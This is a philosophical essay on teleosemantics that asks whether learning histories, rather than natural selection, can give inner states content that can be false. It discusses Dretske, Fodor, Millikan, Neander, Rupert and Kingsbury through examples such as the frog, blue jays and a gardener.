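# Whether Learning Without Selection Can Give Inner States Their Meaning

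## What it takes for an inner state to be about something

Beliefs, perceptions and desires are about things. A belief that spring is coming, for example, is about spring. Philosophers call what a state is about, or what it presents as being the case, its content. According to a family of theories called teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its function, meaning what it is for, or on the function of the system that produces or uses it. Most teleosemanticists explain functions by selection, with natural selection as the model case. But people learned to think about much of what they think about, and it is an open question whether a history of learning could play the role in determining content that selection plays in these theories.

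The standard example is the frog, which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, observed choosing its food by size and movement alone. It leaps at any object the size of an insect or a worm that moves like one, and it will starve among food that keeps still. A bit of dangled meat fools it, and so would a pellet flicked past its nose. They also recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the eye. One group of fibres fired when a small dark object entered their patch of the visual field, but not for the straight edge of a large one. These fibres stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass before the eye, but responded strongly when they placed a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object.

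Suppose such a signal goes off, the tongue shoots out, and the frog gets a fly. A minute later the same signal goes off and the frog gets a pellet. It is natural to call the second event a mistake, because the signal's content was that there was a fly over there, and there was no fly. This is misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that does not fit how things are. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, calls the frog the fairy-tale animal of philosophers who work on the subject. They have good reason to care about misrepresentation, since many of them hold that a state which could never be wrong would not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example that a state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on the others.

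Any such mistake involves three things, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates with a more everyday example. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The three things are the person's inner state, the object they apply it to (the paper), and the state's content (cat). The person is mistaken because the object doesn't match the content. A theory of content has to explain why the content is cat when the state was caused by paper.

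### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest proposal appeals to causes. On what the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the crude causal theory, a state represents that a thing of some kind is present if and only if things of that kind always cause the state. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in bad light and comes to believe that there is a cat in the garden. Since the fox caused her belief, cats are not what always causes beliefs of this type, and the content cannot be that a cat is present. The nearest thing that does always cause them is a cat or a small fox. There was a cat or a small fox in the garden, so on this theory Joan was right. The same reasoning applies to every candidate error, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what the state is about. The frog's signal comes to mean "fly or pellet or bit of meat", and the frog is never wrong. Philosophers call this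 the disjunction problem, after the "or". *Covariance II* notes a different difficulty in its discussion of Fodor, which is that plenty of cats never cause anyone to think of a cat.

An example in Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) counts against the view that a state is about its usual cause, even if other things sometimes cause it. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose, though Papineau doesn't claim this of real vervets, that they give the eagle call on the slightest pretext, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. This would make sense, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. Eagles are then not the usual cause of the call, yet it still seems to be about eagles. A defender of the causal view can deny this and say that the call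 is about eagles-or-clouds-or-aeroplanes, but that brings back the disjunction and makes the false alarms true again.

Another repair is to define a state's content as whatever causes it in favourable conditions, where only the right things cause it. Its defenders must then say what makes conditions favourable without mentioning what the state is about. Defining favourable conditions as those in which the perceptual system works properly already relies on the notion of a function.

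### Selection as a standard of success

Correlations are facts about what does happen, but error requires a standard that a state can fail to meet. Biological functions seem to provide one. In every healthy animal, the heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function.

The selected-effects theory explains the difference by history. Pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, so hearts that pumped spread. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to help them spread. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the one most often cited for bodily traits, an item's proper function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes.

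An older analysis by Larry Wright was looser. Wright held that a thing's function is Z if Z results from the thing's being there and the thing is there because it results in Z. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current that flows through him prevents him from letting go, so his grip is there because it conducts electricity. Conducting electricity would then be the grip's function. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, including Wright, who later required that the effect also be good in some way. Defenders of the selected-effects theory require selection instead. On both views, a thing does not have a function merely because its effect keeps it going.

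Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, name two virtues of the theory. First, it makes functions explanatory, because identifying a trait's function helps explain why the trait exists. Second, it allows for malfunction, because a trait's history determines its function, while its present structure determines whether it can perform that function. A heart in arrest still has the function of pumping. Rival theories identify functions with contributions to the present working of a larger system, and critics say these theories have trouble with such cases. On the history-based theory, the claim that a heart is "supposed to" pump states a fact about the past and does not imply that anyone should do anything.

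A function also doesn't have to be performed often. Papineau points out that sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though nearly all of them die before reaching one. In the same way, the nervous monkeys' call can still mean "eagle" even though there was rarely an eagle when they gave it, because the call helped them only on those few occasions and not when it made them look up at clouds.

The frog is a harder case. Ancestral frogs benefited from their signal when it led them to insects but not when it led them to specks of dirt, which suggests that the signal fails, by the standard of what it was selected for, when a pellet triggers it. Fodor objected that we could equally say natural selection favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things, since most of those in the frog's ponds were flies. The usual reply, as with hearts, is that when two effects go together, only one may have contributed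 to selection. But in the frog both contributed, because it got its food by detecting small, dark, moving things. An appeal to selection alone therefore does not settle whether the signal is about food or about small, dark, moving things.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal represents, depending on whether they look at the signal's user or its producer. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look at the user, the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. They ask what its job is, and what had to be present for the signal to guide it to success when it did that job in the past. Millikan's answer is frog food. Papineau's is a flying insect, because the prey-catching system's particular job is to catch insects, and it has done that job even if the stomach then fails to digest them. Neander looks at the producer, the visual pathway. Selection can favour a pathway only for sensitivities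 it has, and no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutritional value. The pathway responded to something small, dark and moving, so Neander takes that to be the content. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything, but a frog with a damaged thalamus that snaps at the experimenter's hand has.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, as an objection to the user's side. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that occurs in response to red things. They start climbing hills at dawn to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. The mutation spreads only for that reason. On the user's side's account, the state is about the absence of snorf, though a living kimu may never have met one. On Neander's theory it is about red, which is the answer most people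 expect. Papineau replies that people who expect this answer are tacitly imagining kimu with general-purpose eyesight, and that if the state does nothing except keep its owner away from a predator, there is little wrong with saying that it is about the predator. That seems fair as a reading of the bare story, but it makes the content of a state depend on how much else the animal can do with it, which some will see as a drawback. Both sides base the standard of correctness on a history of selection, so a difficulty about that history affects both.

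### Contents that no ancestor had

Owls have hunted voles for a very long time, and natural selection plausibly shaped a state in the owl's brain for keeping track of them. But people also recognise traffic lights, microwave heaters and television celebrities, to use Garson and Papineau's examples. No one's ancestors had more children because they could tell a red light from a green one. If content depends on function, and function depends on the selection of genes, it is hard to see how anyone can think about traffic lights. Some critics extend the worry to things that could never have affected anyone's fitness, because they lie in the future or because, like quarks, they are everywhere and so favour no variant over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no naturalistic theory of content yet makes clear how people think about democracy or carburettors.

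Combination solves part of the problem. Papineau doubts that anybody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before he wrote it down, but the thought consists of familiar concepts, and the system for combining them may well have a selected function. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can indicate a distance and direction that no bee has danced before. But this leaves open how the parts get their meaning, since nobody supposes that genes spread because they gave people the concept of a table.

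Philosophers have two broad strategies for explaining the parts. Some, including Neander, use selection to explain basic perceptual states and other principles to explain the concepts that people build on them. Others use selection throughout, but look beyond the selection of genes to selection in what children copy from their parents, or in learning itself. Both strategies have to include learning, since people learn what a traffic light is, but they can include it in quite different ways.

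### Three questions about learning

In natural selection, variants in a population leave more or fewer descendants because of their effects, without anyone choosing among them. In artificial selection, people choose which variants to keep or copy, as a dog breeder does. Learning is a lasting change in an individual's inner states or dispositions that results from its own experience. One form is operant conditioning, in which reward makes a behaviour more frequent. Another is classical conditioning, in which two stimuli merely occur together until one comes to signal the other, as a bell comes to signal food. This definition of learning leaves open whether variants compete while an animal learns, and whether anything gets copied.

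Artificial selection should be treated separately because it involves purposes. Teleosemantics is meant to explain original content, which is content that doesn't derive from someone else's thoughts. Papineau therefore treats codes and computer languages as a separate case, since conscious designers gave them their representational functions, and he holds that original representation requires a blind process. When a person does the selecting, one could conclude that any resulting content derives from that person, or one could hold that selection for an effect confers a function no matter who or what does the selecting.

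Philosophers disagree about whether learning is itself a kind of selection. Millikan, Papineau and Justin Garson have said that trial-and-error learning is, because it keeps some behaviours or brain connections and discards others because of their effects. Justine Kingsbury has replied that selection requires things that reproduce and form lineages, and that these are hard to find in a learning brain. Another possibility is that operant conditioning is selection but classical conditioning is not, since a dog comes to associate a bell with food whether or not the association has any useful effect.

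*Do learned states get their functions from an evolved learning mechanism?* Evolution may have given animals a mechanism whose function is to produce states suited to whatever surroundings they meet. A state it produces would then have what Millikan calls a derived function, even if nothing like that state had existed before. All learned content might arise in this way, or only some of it, or learned states might have functions in their own right. This question is separate from whether learning is a form of selection. An evolved mechanism could give functions to the states it produces without working by selection. If it does work by selection, that process could create functions even if it did not evolve to do so.

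Garson and Papineau observe that the familiar mechanisms that select within a lifetime, including operant conditioning and the immune system, are also products of evolution. A learned state in an ordinary animal therefore tends to have the same function on either account, which makes the two accounts easy to confuse.

*Would learning without selection be enough to give inner states their meaning?* For someone who counts all learning as selection, the question is whether learning also needs evolution. For everyone else, it is about learning itself. If learning is enough, the learner's own history, such as its rewards and corrections, can set a standard that its states may then fail to meet. Otherwise, a history without selection is only a record of what caused what, and the disjunction problem returns. An intermediate view is that learning supplies some of what content requires and other sources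 supply the rest. It is hard to settle the question with evolved animals, since all of them have selection in their past. The relevant cases are learners without ancestors. One is Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a person that forms by chance in a swamp and then starts to learn. Artificial neural networks are a case that already exists.

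## Dretske's case that learning gives states their meaning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried twice to show how learning can give an inner state content that can be false. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he relied on the information a state carries while its owner learns to use it. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he added functions, which he thought a state could acquire within one animal's lifetime.

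### Content from a period of learning

Dretske starts from information, which he takes to exist whether or not anyone makes use of it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a general definition, in which r is the signal and k is whatever the receiver already knows:

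A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r and k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 because he thinks that perfect copying should not lose information. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. One signal might make a second event 0.91 probable, and the second might make a third 0.91 probable, while the first made the third only about 0.83 probable. The first signal would then carry no information about the third event, even though each link met the standard. To make a probability of 1 achievable, Dretske holds some background conditions fixed, such as that a gauge's spring is not broken.

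On this definition, information cannot be false. A gauge that reads "half full" when the tank is empty does not carry the information that there is petrol. Beliefs can be false, though, and Dretske explains how by comparing them to maps. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. It still means this when a mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Dretske thinks that brain states acquire such roles during learning, without anyone assigning them.

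Dretske's example is a child learning what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other things, and correct the child's answers, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has set off a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird. The child's belief is false because training fixed the structure's content, and whatever sets it off later does not change that content.

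In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), Fodor called Dretske's appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". One of his objections is that no principled line marks where the period ends. Children pass gradually from learning a concept to using it, so when a two-year-old calls an aeroplane a bird, it may be an error or part of the training. Dretske could accept that some early uses are neither true nor false, since most boundaries between stages of life are vague. But his account relies on this boundary to distinguish truth from falsity, and Fodor doubts that a vague boundary can do that.

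He also objects that the proposal covers only learned states, so it cannot explain how an innate state could be wrong. Dretske allowed that some structures might be innate, but then something other than the individual's learning has to give them their content.

In his main objection, Fodor grants Dretske a perfect training period, in which the child says "bird" to all the birds and to nothing else. A week later an aeroplane sets off the same structure, as one presumably would have done during training if it had flown over. So the training established a correlation with birds or aeroplanes, and the child who says "bird" to an aeroplane is right. Dretske can't reply that only actual events count, because he defines information by lawful dependence, which covers what would happen as well as what does. Fodor points out that Dretske reasons the same way about someone on a planet that has both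 water and a different liquid that looks just like it. Dretske holds that if this person learns "water" from samples of only one of the two, the person's concept covers both.

One way out is to say that the teacher would have corrected the child for calling an aeroplane a bird, but not for calling a bird one. Fodor answers that the content would then depend on what the teacher meant to teach, which a theory of original content can't rely on. His answer works when a teacher does the correcting, but some correction involves no teacher. An animal that eats the wrong thing gets sick, and the sickness corrects it even though no one meant to teach it anything.

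Fodor left open the possibility of a causal theory. He thought people can tell normal from abnormal causes of a state only when the state is for something, and in 1984 he was willing to appeal to functions that nobody had intended. Dretske also appealed to functions in his next theory, and he traced them to learning.

### How a state gets recruited

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske speaks of indicating where he had earlier spoken of carrying information. An inner state indicates a condition if, given certain background conditions, the state occurs only when the condition holds. A state that only indicates cannot misrepresent anything. The state comes to represent the condition when it acquires the function of indicating it, which Dretske thinks can happen when learning gives the state control over behaviour.

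Blue jays learning to avoid monarch butterflies are a good example. Monarchs taste foul to birds because of the milkweed they feed on, and a single experience is enough to put a young blue jay off them (Carr, 2019, *Jay vomiting*). Experienced jays also avoid viceroys, which have a similar pattern. Textbooks long presented the viceroy as a tasty butterfly protected by its resemblance to the monarch, but a biologist who taught the case for years concedes in *Readers wildlife photos and a biology lesson* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) that this story is not quite correct. According to Learn Butterflies, viceroys are unpalatable too, and a true case of a palatable mimic is the spicebush swallowtail, which resembles the toxic pipevine swallowtail.

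Suppose a young jay lives in a wood where pipevine swallowtails are the only dark butterflies with a blue sheen. Whenever it sees one, a certain state, C, occurs in its visual system. C indicates that a toxic butterfly is present, but at first it doesn't affect whether the jay pecks. Then the jay eats one of the butterflies and gets sick. This changes its brain so that, from then on, C makes it turn away.

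Dretske is interested in why the brain changed in this way. C came to control the turning away because it had occurred when a toxic butterfly was in front of the jay. If C had occurred with edible butterflies instead, the jay would not have been sick and the link would not have formed. Dretske uses the term "recruitment" for the process by which learning enlists C as a cause of a movement because of what C indicates. C thereby acquires the function of indicating toxic butterflies, and so it represents that one is present. Suppose the jay later encounters a spicebush swallowtail, which is edible. If C occurs and the jay turns away, C has misrepresented the butterfly as toxic.

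The account is the same when the rat learns from a reward instead of sickness. A rat in a box gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. The rat has an inner state that indicates that the light is on. This state comes to cause bar-pressing, and so acquires the function of indicating that the light is on.

Dretske wanted this account to show how the content of beliefs can explain behaviour. He distinguishes the cause that triggers a movement from the cause that structures it. The sight of a dark butterfly triggers the jay's turning away by setting off C. The structuring cause explains why C makes the jay turn away rather than peck. It lies in the jay's past, and what C indicated is part of it. A purely physical description of C might be enough to explain the trigger, but Dretske thinks it leaves out why the jay has this connection between C and turning away.

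### Whether evolution could do the same work

Some moths dive when they hear a bat's sonar, without having to learn to. They too have an inner state that indicates something and causes a suitable movement. But Dretske denies that what the state indicates in an individual moth explains why it causes the movement. The moth's genes built the connection between the state and the movement, and would have built it even if this moth had grown up where the same sound came from something harmless. Selection explains why so many moths have the connection, since bats ate more of the moths without it, but in Dretske's view it does not explain why this moth behaves as it does.

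Dretske allowed that evolution gives the senses the function of indicating things, and he did not deny that it can give states contents too. Kubota (2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護*, a defence of Dretske that appeals to both natural and cultural selection, gives the example of vision, whose function is to indicate the shape and movement of objects. Dretske's argument is about which contents can help to explain what an individual does. If it succeeds, an unlearned state may still be about something, but its content will not be the individual's reason for acting.

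The argument follows a point that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober made in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose a school lets children into a certain room only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why every child in the room can read at that level, but not why one of them, Sam, can. To explain that, one would have to look at how Sam learned to read. Sober thought that natural selection works like the rule. It explains how common a trait is in a population, but not why an individual has it, which depends on the genes of the individual's parents and on its own development.

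Karen Neander replied that the comparison leaves out cumulative selection. The children could read before anyone let them into the room, but complex traits do not exist before selection begins. Suppose that hearing tuned to bats takes several genetic changes. Once selection has spread the first change through the moth population, the second is much more likely to occur in a moth that already has the first. Without selection, the full combination might never have arisen. Selection therefore helps to explain how the trait arose, and Neander concluded that it also helps to explain why individual moths have it.

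Her point about the origin of complex traits seems right, but a defender of Sober can still resist the last step. If selection had gone differently, other moths would have bred and this moth would never have existed, so there is no case in which the same moth lacks the connection because selection did not favour it. This reply assumes that an organism could not have come from other parents. Philosophers broadly agree that anyone who sides with Sober needs some such theory of what makes an individual the same individual in other possible circumstances. Helgeson argues in *Selection and Individuals* that those who side with Neander need one too, because the question is why the same organism has this trait rather than another. One could also reject the test and hold that a cause can help to explain a trait even if the individual could not have existed without that cause.

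Dretske loses part of his argument if Neander is right, since selection would then help to explain why this moth's state makes it dive. He could still say that this explanation depends on what happened when such states occurred in the moth's ancestors, whereas the jay's behaviour depends on what happened to the jay. The difference is real but smaller than it first appears, because today's occurrence of C did not help to form the jay's connection either; an earlier occurrence did. The contrast is between one animal's past and the past of its lineage. That may well matter to whether the jay acts for reasons of its own, but it is harder to see why it should matter to what the jay's state is about.

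### Whether a recruited state has to be reliable

C indicates toxic butterflies only if it never occurs without one, so it matters that the spicebush swallowtail arrived in the wood only after the jay had learned. Dretske lets indication depend on local conditions. For example, tracks in the snow indicate quail in a wood without pheasants, but not in one where pheasants leave identical tracks. If palatable mimics had been in the wood from the start, C would have indicated only that a toxic butterfly or a mimic was present. Learning could then have given C no function beyond indicating that, and the jay would make no mistake about the mimic.

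But mimics usually do live among the species they resemble, since their looks protect them only where birds have learned to avoid the pattern. So in the most natural example of a deceived bird, Dretske's theory implies that the bird is not deceived. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, similarly concludes that, in general, the theory's appeal to learning does not ensure that misrepresentation is possible.

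Ruth Millikan's criticism suggests a remedy. In *Biosemantics* (1989) she argued that a signal, such as the nervous monkeys' eagle call, can have content without being reliable, because its content depends only on the occasions when it led its user to success. Applied to learning, this means it is enough that C occurred when there was a toxic butterfly and that this helps to explain the change in the jay, even if C did not indicate toxic butterflies.

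Learning from a single meal supports her. The jay's brain changed because C, a peck and a dose of poison occurred together once. Whether C would also have occurred in front of some other butterfly had no effect on the jay then. A probability of 1 therefore seems to play no part in the learning that Dretske wants it to explain. However, Carr notes that mimics have to stay fairly rare, because otherwise predators do not learn to avoid the pattern. So there must be some connection between C and poison, though it can be loose.

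How reliable a state needs to be depends on how much harm mistakes do. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, explains the reasoning with contrasting cases. If prey is scarce and attacking the wrong animal does no harm, a predator does best with a state that occurs whenever prey is near, even if it often occurs at other times. If attacking the wrong animal is deadly, the predator needs a state that occurs almost only when there is prey. Rewards would often favour an unreliable state in the first environment, and it is hard to see why that state should not also be about prey.

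Dretske could accept all this and require only that C coincided with poison often enough to explain the jay's learning. His theory would then closely resemble Millikan's, except that it would appeal to consequences for one animal rather than the reproduction of its ancestors. Millikan would still reject his sharp division between learning and evolution, since she treats learning as one way evolved animals adjust to their surroundings. It would also remain open whether recruitment is itself a kind of selection.

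### Properties that always occur together

The butterfly that made the jay sick was toxic, but it was also dark with a blue sheen, a pipevine swallowtail, and an insect. All of these properties were present before the jay got sick, so it is not obvious why C should be about one of them rather than another.

Dretske discussed a case of this kind in his first theory. Everything a child learns to call water contains oxygen atoms, so every signal the child learned to respond to also carried the information that oxygen was present. He answered that the child has not become sensitive to oxygen, and that one can check this by offering the child rust or air. If the child does not call them water, the child's concept is not of oxygen.

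The test works for the child because the child responds differently when water and oxygen occur separately. It gives an awkward result for the jay, which turns away from a harmless mimic with the same pattern but eats a white butterfly with the poison hidden inside. By this test the jay is sensitive to the pattern, so C would be about dark butterflies with a blue sheen. The mimic is one, so the jay would be right about it. To count the jay's avoidance of the mimic as an error, Dretske has to appeal to what made the jay sick, which was the poison and not the pattern.

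That answer is reasonable, but it does not single out a species. Suppose a jay that has learned about monarchs avoids a viceroy. The jay is mistaken if its inner state means "monarch", but right if the state means "foul-tasting butterfly", because viceroys taste foul too. The bad meal itself does not determine which of these the state means.

Fodor raises the same worry about natural selection, as in his example of the frog and the flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with imaginary rabbits whose neurons fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Selection may have favoured their sensitivity to dogs, or to anything that looks like a dog. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs prey on rabbits and mere look-alikes do not. Nicholas Agar responds that, by that reasoning, the neurons should be about a certain sort of predator rather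 than about dogs.

Each of these arguments also applies to the jay, with the poison in place of the dog's teeth. The difficulty therefore gives no reason to prefer selection to learning as a source of content. Both processes can distinguish two properties if the properties sometimes occur separately and the difference has consequences. A jay that eats several harmless mimics may stop avoiding the pattern, or may learn to tell the two butterflies apart if its eyes are good enough. If two properties always occur together, neither learning nor selection can distinguish them by their effects.

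### Learning histories without functions

Other philosophers have kept the idea that an individual's history fixes content but dropped the appeal to functions. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz proposed that a concept is about the things that reliably cause it, provided that things of that kind also caused the concept to form. Suppose a child forms a concept after seeing some birds. Aeroplanes might have caused it to form but did not, so the concept is not about them, however often they trigger it later. Prinz avoids Fodor's argument about what would have happened during training. His account also does not require a teacher or a date on which learning ends.

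Each actual cause of the concept still belonged to many kinds, such as birds, animals and things that look like birds. Requiring reliable causation rules out animals in general, because cats do not set off the concept. It does not so easily rule out things that look like birds, which set off the concept at least as reliably as birds do. Much also depends on the first encounter. If a child forms a concept from a convincing toy bird, it is not clear that the concept is about birds.

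Rupert relies on the whole history of a mental term instead of its beginning. His theory applies to simple terms for natural kinds, such as horses or gold, in what Fodor calls the language of thought, a system of symbols in the brain. For each kind of thing, Rupert calculates a success rate:

success rate of K for term t = (occasions on which Ks caused t) / (occasions on which Ks caused any term at all).

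A kind's success rate for a term is how often its members cause that term in a person, as a fraction of the times they cause any term at all. If they have caused terms on 100 occasions, and t was among them on 45, the kind's success rate for t is 0.45. The term refers to the kind with the highest rate. Horses cause a "horse" thought about 99 per cent of the time when they cause any thought at all, so the term is about horses, even if only 5 per cent of someone's "horse" thoughts come from actual horses and the rest come from conversation or other thoughts. Cows occasionally cause a "horse" thought on a dark night, but they usually cause "cow" thoughts, so a person who applies "horse" to a cow is wrong.

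Unlike Dretske in his original theory, Rupert does not require that the state occur only when the thing is there. He asks how regularly the thing causes the state, not what share of the state's occurrences the thing causes. Godfrey-Smith's predator, with its many false alarms, is therefore no problem for him.

Rare encounters are harder for the theory to handle. Suppose someone has met hundreds of horses and one donkey, which they took for a horse. The donkey's success rate for "horse" is 1 out of 1, higher than the horses' 99 per cent, so the theory implies that the term refers to donkeys. Rupert suggests that the theory could require a statistically significant difference between rates, which one donkey is not enough to establish. But then the horses' rate is not significantly higher than the donkey's either, so the theory assigns the term no kind until the person has met more donkeys.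 The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a child who has heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" many times but has seen few pigs. If the question causes pig thoughts more dependably than pigs do, the child's term might refer to the question.

The restriction to natural kinds also limits what the theory can do for the larger question. Traffic lights and microwave heaters are not natural kinds, and concepts of such things made learning look necessary. It is also unclear whether a success rate gives a standard of correctness. It is unusual for a cow to set off "horse", but it takes a further step to call this an error. Rupert would answer that a theory of reference is justified by the psychological explanations it makes possible, and that people explain a great deal by saying what someone was thinking about. Dretske and Millikan also require a fact about what the state is for.

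### Whether a designer can install a thought

Dretske applied his view to machines in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). By intelligence he meant something everyone has in some amount, like money, rather than something only people above the average have, like wealth. On his view, a system that performs cleverly acts intelligently only if it has thoughts and what it thinks helps to explain what it does.

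A machine whose responses are built in at the factory has trouble meeting this requirement. Suppose an engineer connects a heat sensor to a sprinkler because the sensor indicates fire. The fact that the sensor indicates fire explains the connection, but only because the engineer knew it. Like the moth, the machine has a useful connection that did not come from its own interaction with the world. Dretske therefore assumed that a state's content can govern a system's behaviour only if the system acquired the state through suitable interaction with its environment.

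Paul McNamara questioned that assumption in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published with the paper. He distinguished between a system acquiring a state that represents something and a state coming to represent something after the system already has it. Engineers could therefore build in states that do not yet represent anything but are "destined" to acquire particular contents once the machine starts operating. The machine would still need a history, but it would not have to develop the states itself.

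Whether this would satisfy Dretske depends on what keeps such a state connected to behaviour. If the engineer's wiring alone does so, the machine is in the same position as the moth. But if bad results would weaken the connection, the machine's own past would help explain why the connection persists, though not how it began. Nicholas Shea has since built a theory of content on this kind of persistence.

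## Whether learning is itself a kind of selection

If learning selects beliefs as evolution selects traits, a belief about traffic lights could have a function even though nobody's ancestors had that belief. Teleosemanticists could then explain learned content the way they explain the content of the frog's signal. Papineau argued for this in *Reality and Representation* (1987). He explained purposes by past selection, as other defenders of the selected-effects theory do, but he did not limit selection to genes.

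His example, which Kingsbury (2008) examines closely in *Learning and Selection*, is a child learning the word "blue". Adults respond warmly when the child has a belief that leads it to say something like "blue" while pointing at a blue thing. The child's tendency to have this belief in front of blue things becomes fixed, while its tendency to have a belief that leads it to say "red" dies out.

### Beliefs compared with mutations

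A selection process needs variants to select from. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, suggests that learners have an innate tendency to strengthen neural pathways that lead to certain results and to discourage others. Which pathways are available depends on a person's circumstances and training in language, on knocks on the head, and perhaps on pure chance in the brain. He compares these pathways to mutations. This would explain why two people who both believe there is an ice-cream in front of them will both reach for it when hungry, even if their brain states have nothing physical in common. Each person's learning kept whatever happened to have the right effect. He cites artificial neural networks as an example, since they can start from random conditions and reach similar high-level structures through similar teaching.

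What someone does because of a belief depends on what they want, so it is less obvious what effect a belief could be selected for. Papineau answers in the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that beliefs "get selected at one remove", because they are good at causing actions that bring about what the person desires. The belief that there is ice-cream in the freezer leads a hungry person to go to the freezer, and the trip succeeds only if there is ice-cream there, which is what the person believes.

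Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic Representation*, a review of the 1987 book, found it plausible that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have functions, but close to incredible that each belief has one. He pointed out that hair plausibly has a function, but it is very implausible that each particular hair has its own. He also thought that a state can surely be a belief with a definite content before its type has had any chance to be selected. Papineau has a little room to reply, because he specifies that selection acts on the ability to form beliefs of a certain type. But someone who believes a thing for the first time has no record of success with that ability either.

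Desires raise a similar difficulty. Devitt suggests that Papineau would have to say that satisfying a desire is rewarding, and that the reward selects the desire. But many people want to be rich and famous and never are, and their desire still has content.

### What a selection process requires

While Devitt granted the comparison with selection and asked what it could explain, Kingsbury asked whether learning meets the definition of selection at all. She took the definition from *A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001), which was meant to cover evolution, the immune system and operant conditioning. It defines selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction causes some items to replicate more than others. For example, in the immune system, a virus causes some antibody-producing cells to multiply more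 than the rest.

Kingsbury made one change, which was to allow rough copies. "Replication" usually means very exact copying, but natural selection needs only some inheritance from one generation to the next. She still requires some kind of copying, because without it there is only sorting, as when waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones.

It is clear enough what copying means for animals and genes, but not for beliefs. Kingsbury therefore proposes three necessary conditions. B is a copy or descendant of A only if:

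1. B shares some properties with A.
2. A is among the causes of B's existence.
3. B would lack some of these shared properties if A had lacked them.

Something must meet all three conditions to be a copy, but meeting them is not enough. Last week's meal may have given someone the energy to get this week's, and the two may be alike as a result, but this week's meal is not a copy of last week's.

### The pigeon, the child and the gardener

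Operant conditioning looks most like selection. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks at various objects, and occasionally happens to peck a button that delivers food. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Its behaviours vary, and the rewarded one becomes more common. Kingsbury concludes that this may well be a selection process.

Papineau's child seems to learn in the same way, but it is hard to say which belief the adults are rewarding. It would have to be a belief about language, that "blue" means blue, rather than the belief that the thing in front of the child is blue, since infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could praise them for it. Kingsbury objects that children don't need such rewards. Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* discredited the idea that children learn their vocabulary by conditioning.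 Parents often praise the right word, but children learn it without praise as long as people talk to them. Children may still learn some words as Papineau describes, but a word can also get its meaning for a child in some other way.

Kingsbury's own example is deliberately more favourable to Papineau. A gardener spends five years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. She starts with two hypotheses, that variety A will thrive in the soil as it is and that variety B will. Variety A does better, so she gives up on B and tries two modified hypotheses, that A will thrive in more acidic soil and that it will thrive in less acidic soil. More acid helps. She then modifies that hypothesis to include added nutrients, gets good tomatoes several times running, and comes to believe that this is the way to grow them.

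The hypotheses form a family tree in which the better ones have descendants and the worse ones die out. But the best one has no descendants, because a hypothesis reproduces by giving rise to modified versions of itself, and the gardener stops modifying once he has the best one. This last hypothesis had to pass several trials before the gardener believed it, and Kingsbury points out that during those trials it was surviving rather than reproducing. This counts against the reply that selection only has to produce the belief and need not maintain it afterwards.

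Perhaps what reproduces is the planting, or the event of calling the hypothesis to mind each spring, rather than the hypothesis itself. Both keep recurring after the rival hypotheses have gone. But this year's planting doesn't seem to come from last year's. Both plantings come from the gardener's standing belief, just as the same bone marrow makes one red blood cell after another without any being the offspring of an earlier one. The pigeon's pecks have the same problem if they all come from a lasting state of the pigeon. Kingsbury replies on the selectionist's behalf that a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions. She concludes that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be selection, though it takes a carefully arranged example to make this plausible.

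The comparison with hearts seems weaker than she allows. A mother's heart and her child's belong to one lineage because the mother's body copied her genes and passed them on. But a single belief stays in the gardener's head from one spring to the next, without being copied. Still, last year's good harvest is part of the reason the gardener plants the same way this year, and if she had not added acid then, she might well not add it now. So the plantings meet the three conditions, but the two meals meet them too.

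### Whether an animal can learn the wrong thing

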